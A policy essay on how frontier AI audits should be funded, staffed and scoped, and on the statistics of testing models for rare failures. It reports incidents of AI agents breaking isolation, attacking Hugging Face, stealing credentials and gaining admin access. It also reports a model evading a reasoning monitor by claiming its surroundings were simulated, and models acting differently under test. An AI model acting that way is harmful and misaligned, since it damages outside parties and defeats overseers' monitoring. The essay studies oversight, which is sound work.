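| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Whom the auditor has to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | Whoever controls the appointment |
| Board audit committee | Independent directors | The developer | The directors |
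| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer, at a set fee | The regulator |
| Pooled levy | The fund | All developers | The fund |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer |
| Public funding | The government | Taxpayers | The government |
| Philanthropy | Assessor and developer, by agreement | Donors | Donors, and the developer for access |

The smallest change would be to have an audit committee appoint and pay the auditor. Since 2002, American listed companies have had to let a committee of independent directors hire, pay and oversee the financial auditor. This costs almost nothing and stops managers from firing an auditor who has embarrassed them. But the directors' duty is to the company, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside it. Audit committees can also miss problems within the company. Enron's was chaired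 by a former accounting professor and did not prevent the company's accounting fraud.

A regulator could instead assign the auditor and set the fee. Officials could then favour a friendly auditor for a company the government likes, or a hostile one for a company it doesn't, so they should draw lots whenever more than one firm is suitable. In a small profession, there may be only one. Suppose there are four licensed firms. If one built the developer's monitoring software, another has just finished a term as the developer's auditor, and a third has no biologists, only the fourth is eligible.

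Under a pooled levy, developers pay into a common fund that appoints the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for the top companies in 2025. Even the lower figure exceeds the $6 million estimate for a full audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

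Their formula is based on capital spending, which excludes rent, so it would undercharge a developer that rents its computers. Total computing cost would be a better basis. A bigger weakness is that they want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. If contributions are voluntary, the companies can together withhold money from a fund that keeps appointing strict assessors. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but if the fund's managers had poor judgement, every developer would be stuck with the assessors those managers chose.

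Having insurers pay the auditor is attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie recall that a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. It became the first TÜV, the German name for such inspection bodies. Boiler owners bore much of the damage themselves, and accidents were common enough to learn from. Neither is true of AI catastrophes. If a developer has a $500 million policy and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, the insurer's expected loss is $500,000 a year. An audit that halves the risk is therefore worth $250,000 a year to the insurer but $25 million a year to society. Insurers won't pay for that audit unless the law requires developers to carry far more cover, which insurers may refuse to sell.

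Governments can pay auditors directly. Britain's AI Security Institute already has £66 million a year, and the American draft bill would have given its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $100 million. Such sums could pay for many audits. But taxpayers would cover a cost that some of the world's richest companies can easily afford, and ministers can cut the auditors' budget. A government that wants to use a model for defence may also not welcome a report that the model is unsafe.

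### Evaluators who live on donations

AI evaluators now rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR has never taken money from AI companies. It depends on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and said in December 2025 that it accepted no compensation for evaluations done with developers.

METR has also become stricter about its donors. In an earlier online post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder Beth Barnes was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of METR's funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

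Refusing this money has not left METR short of funds. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. According to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, it announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes the money as commitments, so METR may not receive all of it at once. At $300,000 per person-year, $71 million would pay for about 237 person-years, slightly more than the central estimate for auditing ten developers for one year. But METR had only around 35 employees, and Barnes said its difficulty was finding researchers, even with advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

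Philanthropy could therefore pay for the first few audits, but a permanent legal duty can't depend on donors' continuing interest. Donors' wealth may also depend on the companies under audit. Redwood Research, METR's partner in the OpenAI investigations, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of this funding depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. If AI shares crashed after a serious accident, funding for auditors might run out just when the public most wanted audits.

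METR has already faced an accusation of this kind. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that its funding traced back to a foundation that benefits from the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without checking it. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, doesn't name the foundation. A law could require assessors to disclose any large donor's holdings in AI companies, but they would then lose donors who value their privacy.

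METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for its evaluations, research and engineering. A developer could withdraw this without breaking a contract. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need access to the next model may avoid findings that could jeopardise that access. An audit law could require developers to supply whatever the audit needs and make auditors pay the normal price for any other use of the models. Research groups would then need bigger budgets, since an AI agent that works for hours uses many tokens.

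### Fixed terms and personal ties

If each auditor served a single four-year term that the company could neither shorten nor renew, an auditor would not lose the following year's fee for writing a harsh report. British listed companies must already change their financial auditor at least every 20 years. Each change adds work because the new team has to learn how the company operates. If the first audit takes 20 person-years and each later one takes 15, the average is 16.25 person-years over a four-year term and 15.25 over twenty years. For ten developers, the shorter term would take about ten extra person-years annually, or $3 million, which is a low price for the added independence. But a firm near the end of one term still needs its next appointment, so fixed terms work best when someone other than the developers appoints the auditors.

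After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors still depended on their clients because they could lose the audit fee. A similar ban in AI would deprive developers of some of their best advisers, since a specialist who can find a flaw in a monitoring system often knows how to fix it. The auditor could still explain the flaw and recommend a fix, as long as another firm carried out the work.

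A developer can also reward a lenient auditor with a job. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Some of METR's technical staff recently came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the other direction, Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes AI companies hiring a series of outside experts. One of them, Dean Ball, co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues and joined OpenAI in 2026. Hashim compares this hiring to the revolving door between regulators and industry.

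A long ban on joining a client would deter fewer engineers from becoming auditors if they were paid while they waited. If ten auditors a year left for developers and each received $400,000 for waiting twelve months, the total would be $4 million a year, which a levy could cover.

Shares are harder to deal with. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. Someone with $2 million of shares in one developer also gains when a rival gets a bad report, so keeping former employees off audits of their old employer is not enough. A strict rule would bar them from auditing any frontier developer until they had sold their shares. Because so few people are qualified, a legislature might allow shareholders to advise on narrow technical points, provided they had no say in the audit's conclusion.

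### Whether competition makes auditors better

Scholl mainly criticizes Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers that compete for developers' business. If every licensed verifier's approval has the same legal value, a developer has no commercial reason to pay for more than the minimum. A verifier that invents a better test for deception loses clients to faster, cheaper competitors if the test takes two more months to run. Pressure from customers may not correct this. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because they could die in a fire, but some buyers of AI would prefer fewer restrictions and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

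Fathom's Andrew Freedman relies on licensing to keep standards up, since a verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. That threat is weak because catastrophes are so rare. Freedman also argues that independent verifiers would "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl replies that vaccines are still politically contested even though they are safe.

A related proposal, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, would let verifiers penalise developers. Scholl regards this as a real difference, since a verifier whose only sanction is to drop a client loses business by using it. But verifiers that could fine their clients would still have to compete for them, so the power to fine is of little use unless someone other than the developer appoints the verifier.

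Auditors in Illinois should face less pressure to work quickly than they would in a system where a model needs approval before release, because the Illinois audit doesn't hold up a launch. They still face pressure to keep their fees low and be agreeable as long as the developer hires them.

Scholl also rejects random assignment, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. A lottery with equal odds would do that, but a regulator could preserve competition by giving better auditors better odds. Suppose it plants ten faults in a practice system, and three firms find nine, six and three of them. It could then give those firms a 50%, 33% and 17% chance, respectively, of each new appointment. The firms would compete to find faults, and developers would not choose their auditors. Ten faults are too few to rank firms reliably, so the regulator would need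 to repeat the exercise with new faults each time. A firm could also become good at finding the kinds of fault that regulators know how to plant while missing others.

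## Setting the depth of the audit and the auditor's access

How much an auditor can find depends on how long the audit lasts and what the developer must show the auditor. Even an auditor whom a regulator picks by lottery will miss a great deal if the developer allows only two weeks and access only through a chat window.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the audit lasts longer, and the auditor has more access and relies less on trust.

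An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditors put their own test questions to several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off. They also read a small set of internal documents and ask key staff who reports to whom. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and basic faults in safeguards, but not abilities that take skill to draw out, systems the company never mentioned, or procedures that are written down but not followed. They mostly have to accept what the company tells them, and the paper concedes that some other fields' standards would not count this as an audit.

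An AAL-2 audit, for moderate assurance, lasts months and examines the company as well as its systems. The auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, remove the safeguards to see what the bare model can do, and interview people in several departments. They also check statistically that the model they tested is the one customers use. The audit should expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and broken promises in the areas the auditors examine. It probably won't catch a company that sets out to deceive them, and it can miss problems in the areas they don't examine. If a company has 40 internal systems and one lacks a monitor, an auditor who examines eight at random has a 20% chance of picking that one.

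AAL-3, high assurance, is meant to catch most deception. Several audit firms work at the company for years, with authority to examine any system or decision and to interview anyone relevant. They review big decisions as managers make them, and software monitors for changes between reviews. They should notice a large training run that the company tried to hide, but they could still miss a fraud in which someone had tampered with the monitoring software.

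At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. The audits are modeled on arms control. Inspectors arrive unannounced, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Separate teams check the same facts independently. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an AI agreement between the United States and China. The audits could still miss an entirely new way of cheating.

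The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026, and it gives outsiders more to rely on than the company's own word. AAL-2 costs more, perhaps $1 million or more per audit, so it makes sense where a mistaken audit would do the most harm. The paper suggests that a company could count as "leading", for example, if in the past year it produced a system within three months of the best at the time. The two highest levels were not yet feasible.

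But AAL-1 is too shallow for a compulsory compliance audit. The Illinois auditor's main job is to find out whether a company did what its safety framework promised, and an AAL-1 audit can't detect a gap between the documents and what people do. A legislature that copies Illinois therefore needs something close to AAL-2 for every company its law covers.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Auditors with *black-box* access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer can. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some internal information, such as samples of the training logs. *White-box* access lets them examine the model's weights and the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and may let them train a copy further.

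If a model refuses all 200 of an auditor's questions about pathogens, an auditor with only black-box access may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. An auditor who can train a copy of the model to stop refusing could ask the questions again and find out.

Training records can matter as much as the model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, on tests of whether a model resists being shut down. Only someone who has seen the training data and test logs can tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test, which would make a good score less meaningful.

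Auditors also need evidence about people and decisions. Release checklists and minutes show who approved a model and which rules they waived. An incident log records what went wrong and how quickly staff responded. A log with no entries for a year would be suspicious at a company that runs thousands of AI agents. In interviews, staff can explain how far the written procedure differs from what they actually do.

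*Compute accounting* means tracking what a company's chips did, to check for work the company hasn't disclosed. Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If its records account for only 90% of the running time in a 30-day month, the missing tenth is enough for about 10^25 operations, the European threshold. Over a year, the gap grows to about 1.3 × 10^26, above the American threshold. Idle or broken chips might explain the gap, but the auditor has to ask whether they do. Brundage and colleagues say this accounting is technically hard, so auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust the company's figures.

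### Why developers hold things back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites commercial sensitivity, as well as the danger of misuse, as a reason for keeping some safety information, such as details of computing and training, from the public. The same concern makes companies wary of auditors. An auditor who works for three rivals knows which training methods succeeded at each and may find it hard to forget them. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, information can be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes over redactions.

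Giving auditors access also increases the risk of theft, because each extra person with a password is another target for thieves. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Anthropic (2023) told a US government agency that auditors should be able to protect valuable intellectual property, because its theft could threaten national security. Privacy law may restrict access to some data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals on the audit team from seeing certain files.

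Most of these are reasons to control how an auditor sees something rather than to hide it. The auditor can read sensitive papers at the company's offices, or work on a company laptop that records what they open. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm can also limit what its own staff know. Apollo Research (2023) described internal software that hides which model and company a researcher is testing, showing only a label such as "model 1".

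Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model on them. Newer methods let a test run without either side seeing the other's confidential material. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the secure computation for one confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that, under another arrangement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". As of January 2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried one such system only on small models that customers don't use.

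Software of this kind cannot replace a conversation with a worried engineer. Illinois gives its auditors access to everything "reasonably necessary", and auditors and companies will sometimes disagree about what that includes. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle such disputes quickly. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is hiding. Financial auditors do something similar when they qualify an opinion because managers withheld evidence.

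### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff are to serve as *embedded assessors*, outsiders who work inside a developer for a time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on "what each evaluation needs", so the four firms have quite different terms.

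Apollo's six researchers can query training checkpoints and see the relevant code, data and reasoning during their four months on the subversion claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

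Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what an employee says only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation*. This would apply if, for example, an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may report the refusal. Requiring confirmation is reasonable because the engineer might be wrong, but OpenAI controls most of the records that could prove him right.

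METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR decides what to look for in it. The two have reached only a preliminary agreement for METR to also study OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce, which is reviewing the company's own alignment tests, can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

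Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI fix problems that appear during training. The work is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but compares it to contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

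### Employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR this kind of access. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
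| People | Six | Six |
| Subject | Four claims about subversion | The company's risks, incidents and practices |
| Systems | Code, data and checkpoints relevant to the claims | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use |
| Staff | Those OpenAI approves | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| What the company may keep back | Material that is infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
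| Publication | Own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | Own findings, with redactions only in narrow categories |
| If the assessor objects to a redaction | It may explain the effect on its conclusions | It may question the redaction in public |

Anthropic's terms are clearly more generous, mainly because METR doesn't have to choose its questions in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of permanently stationing examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

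METR is also the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

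OpenAI's terms also fall short of what Apollo has asked for. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo wants the same access as an employee for a truly independent evaluation, including all useful data, logs and documents, even any that a developer might prefer to hide. Apollo calls the pilot a first step. To OpenAI's credit, it let Apollo publish the conditions and limits of the work, so outsiders can criticise them in detail.

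"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because an ordinary engineer may not be allowed to see the weights or the board's minutes. METR defines it better, as access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". A law that listed the records an auditor may see, and the few exceptions, would be better still.

### What the critics say

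Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of them can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

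Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, says that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's study is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools.

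Four months on four difficult claims might uncover more than four months of unfocused review, so a narrow scope isn't a fault if readers understand it. But the company-approved list of interviewees is a serious weakness. Suppose 200 people work on a project and four of them know about a hidden fault. An assessor who interviews ten people at random has about a 19% chance of meeting at least one of the four. If the company chooses the ten, it can make the chance zero. The assessor's best hope is then that one of the four comes forward, and few will do so if the assessor must first tell their employer.

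Anthropic's approach is also limited by the number of assessors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says large banks get whole teams of examiners. The answer is to have more assessors, or to let each team cover part of the company and state which part.

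### Whether the readiness dates have held

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, provided companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

The date for AAL-2 has slipped. METR got broad access at Anthropic only in October, and OpenAI signed its agreements in November. Apollo's technical access is already at about AAL-2, but its access to staff is well below that level. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and nobody accredits them yet. OpenAI's remark that no standards exist suggests that one of the paper's conditions is still unmet.

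AAL-3 in early 2027 now looks very unlikely. It would require authority to examine any part of a company, payment from someone other than the company, and an oversight body that can read the full reports and inspect the audit. METR already refuses payment from AI companies, but the other two requirements still have to be met. A proper AAL-2 is a realistic target for the first Illinois audits in 2028.

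### The October dismissals

Employees will tell an auditor little if they think they could be fired for it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR staff who investigated that summer's attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

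Korbak says managers told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

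OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and mentions a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not said publicly what the three did, and generally keeps such matters private.

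Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three may have shared something they shouldn't have, which a company is entitled to punish. Either way, the effect on other employees is much the same, because someone who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Its author, Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, calls the clarity of those rules a key early test. The November agreements partly meet this request with a list of approved people, which makes conversations safer for those on it and riskier for everyone else.

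An audit law could allow any employee to give the auditor any information relevant to the audit, whatever their contract says. The auditor would be bound to secrecy, so trade secrets would stay confidential. Employers could still discipline people who sent the same files to a journalist or a rival. The law should also let employees speak to the auditor without their managers' knowledge, which Apollo's terms make difficult.

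### When the auditor should be there

Financial auditors can do much of their work after the year ends because last year's sales don't change, but AI systems keep changing after they are audited. Adding a tool or loosening a filter can make an earlier audit finding untrue, a problem Brundage and colleagues call *configuration drift*. A harmful change made at a random time goes unnoticed for an average of six months under a yearly audit, about two weeks under a monthly check, and half a day if software checks daily.

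A yearly visit is enough for things that change slowly, such as who can delay a release or whether the board reads safety reports. Outside testers have usually examined models just before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations of frontier models that help confirm claims about their abilities and safeguards. A pre-release test comes in time to stop a launch, but the company may already have used the model internally for months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. The company suspended access to the model.

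An auditor who is present during training can see when bad behaviour first appears and what the developer was rewarding at the time. The developer can also fix the problem before spending the whole training budget. But this takes scarce experts away from other work, and most of what they watch will be uneventful. People who share an office for years also tend to become friends, so long-term auditors should rotate.

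Brundage and colleagues would combine these approaches. They want deep reviews of management once or twice a year, extra reviews when a company trains or releases an important model or has a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds. For example, a finding might apply only to one version of a model with a particular filter and no web access. If the developer gives the model web access, the finding lapses until the auditor reviews the model again. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be for a finding to lapse. If small changes count, the audit of a company that adjusts something every day could be permanently lapsed.

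### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The breach of July 2026 shows what each kind of audit timing could have achieved. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. The Associated Press says the agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

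A yearly compliance audit could have helped only if the auditor had examined the right test environment beforehand. A security specialist might have noticed that the agents were poorly isolated. But if the company had promised in its framework only to keep each agent off the internet, and the framework did not cover contact between agents, the auditor could have confirmed that the company kept part of its promise and missed the channel between the agents. Someone would also have had to judge whether the framework was adequate.

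Testing a finished model would probably have missed the problem as well. The agents broke out during a test inside the company, so an examination before public release could have come too late. Questioning one copy of a model also reveals little about what 1,200 copies will do together.

Many safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the breach, according to TecnoAndroid. This is possible but unproven, and the people who say so would be doing the work. At one minute per item, six assessors would need almost five weeks to read 70,000 messages and files. The team that investigated afterwards, two people from METR and one from another non-profit, spent six days on site over three visits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often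 wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reports.

Automatic monitoring had the best chance of stopping the attack, since software can raise an alarm as soon as an isolated agent contacts another machine. The developer should run this monitoring, and the auditor should test whether it works. The auditor could release a harmless test agent that tries to break its isolation, then time how long the company's staff take to notice and shut it down. A yearly audit could include several such drills, all unannounced. After a real incident, the law should require the company to keep all its logs and admit the auditor at once, and the company should not decide how long the investigators stay.

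## Testing how models behave, and why this differs from checking accounts

In a financial audit, the company's bank and customers can confirm many of its figures, but no outside party can confirm how often an AI model will help a stranger make a weapon. Even an auditor with full access has to run the model, record what it does, and infer how it will behave in millions of future conversations.

| | Company accounts | Model behaviour |
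|---|---|---|
| Subject | Transactions that have already happened | What the model would do, including in situations nobody has tried |
| Extent | A finite list of entries | No complete list of possible inputs |
| Repeating a check | Gives the same answer | Can give a different answer |
| Outside confirmation | Banks, customers and suppliers | Usually nobody |
| Unit | Money | None in common |
| Later changes | Last year's sales stay as they were | Any update can alter behaviour |
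| Effect of the auditor | A ledger is the same whoever reads it | A model may act differently if it recognises a test |

A model's behaviour varies between runs because it normally picks each token partly by chance. The same question can produce a refusal on one run and a useful answer on the next. With an agent that works for hours, a small difference at the start can lead to a completely different result.

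The two kinds of work overlap in some ways. Accounts also contain forecasts, such as how many customers will never pay, and auditors accept a reasonable range for these. Outsiders can also sometimes confirm what a model did. When AI agents misused GitHub, a site where programmers share code, during a British government test in July 2026, GitHub could confirm from its own records that they had broken its rules. An auditor could ask for similar confirmation after an incident, but only if the model's actions reached an outsider who kept records.

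Testers also ask what a model can do and whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the second question a significantly harder scientific problem. Financial auditors have little practice with either question because they examine records, which have no capabilities or tendencies to test.

### What carries over

AI auditors can test a control on a sample of cases, as financial auditors do. Anthropic has tried this on its own monitors. In several cybersecurity tests, its models had broken into real outside systems because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills, uploaded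 a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The monitor didn't flag this incident because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. An auditor should run the same kind of check with cases that the company hasn't already used to improve its monitors.

An auditor can also repeat the company's own tests, much as an accountant recalculates the interest on a loan, but unlike the interest calculation, the tests won't give exactly the same result each time. Suppose a company reports that its model failed 60 of 500 runs (12%), and the auditor repeats 200 runs and sees 34 failures (17%). Even if the model and the test were unchanged, a gap at least that big would arise by chance nearly one time in ten, so the auditor should run more tests before accusing anyone of misreporting.

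Auditors can sample logs much as they sample invoices, once they know the logs are complete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search had left out transcripts of some other tests in which the models turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet begun, and found a fourth incident in the missing transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

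The original three incidents involved six runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Random samples are good for estimating how often common errors occur, but to find rare ones, the auditor has to search for warning signs, such as contact with an outside address, and read the transcripts that contain them.

AI systems can do much of this reading, but they can be gullible. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI systems METR used to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

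An auditor must also check that the audited model is the one customers use. One way is to compute a *hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers. Matching hashes show that the weights are identical, but the filters, tools and standing instructions could still differ. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. The compressed copy has a different hash, so the auditor would have to compare the two versions' behaviour statistically.

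Brundage and colleagues say that configuration drift can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. AISI suggests testing again after significant changes to a model, such as further training for a particular field or a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). It also suggests retesting when outsiders develop a way for users to get more out of the same model.

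### The mathematics of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent, meaning that its outcome doesn't depend on the others. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound, the auditor finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

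*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean runs, the auditor can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But a model that handles a million runs a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million clean runs.

The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible, so the true rate may be much lower, but passing the test is weak evidence of that. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, and would then fail about 100 times a day in use. If the auditor sees one failure in 3,000 runs, the upper bound rises from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

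Cost makes this a practical problem, especially for agents. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and 3 million about $500 million. Asking a chatbot a short question costs a tiny fraction of the price of one run. An auditor can therefore get a tight bound on how a chatbot answers one message, but not on what an agent does in a day's work.

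### Why tests are rarely independent or representative

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Usually neither is true.

Suppose an auditor writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times, for 3,000 runs in all. If a failure depends entirely on the scenario, the 100 repeats add nothing, and the auditor really has 30 observations and an upper bound of about 10%. More often the repeats add something. Survey statisticians approximate the effective number of observations as

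*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With 100 runs per scenario and *ρ* of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Writing more scenarios would therefore help more than repeating the old ones.

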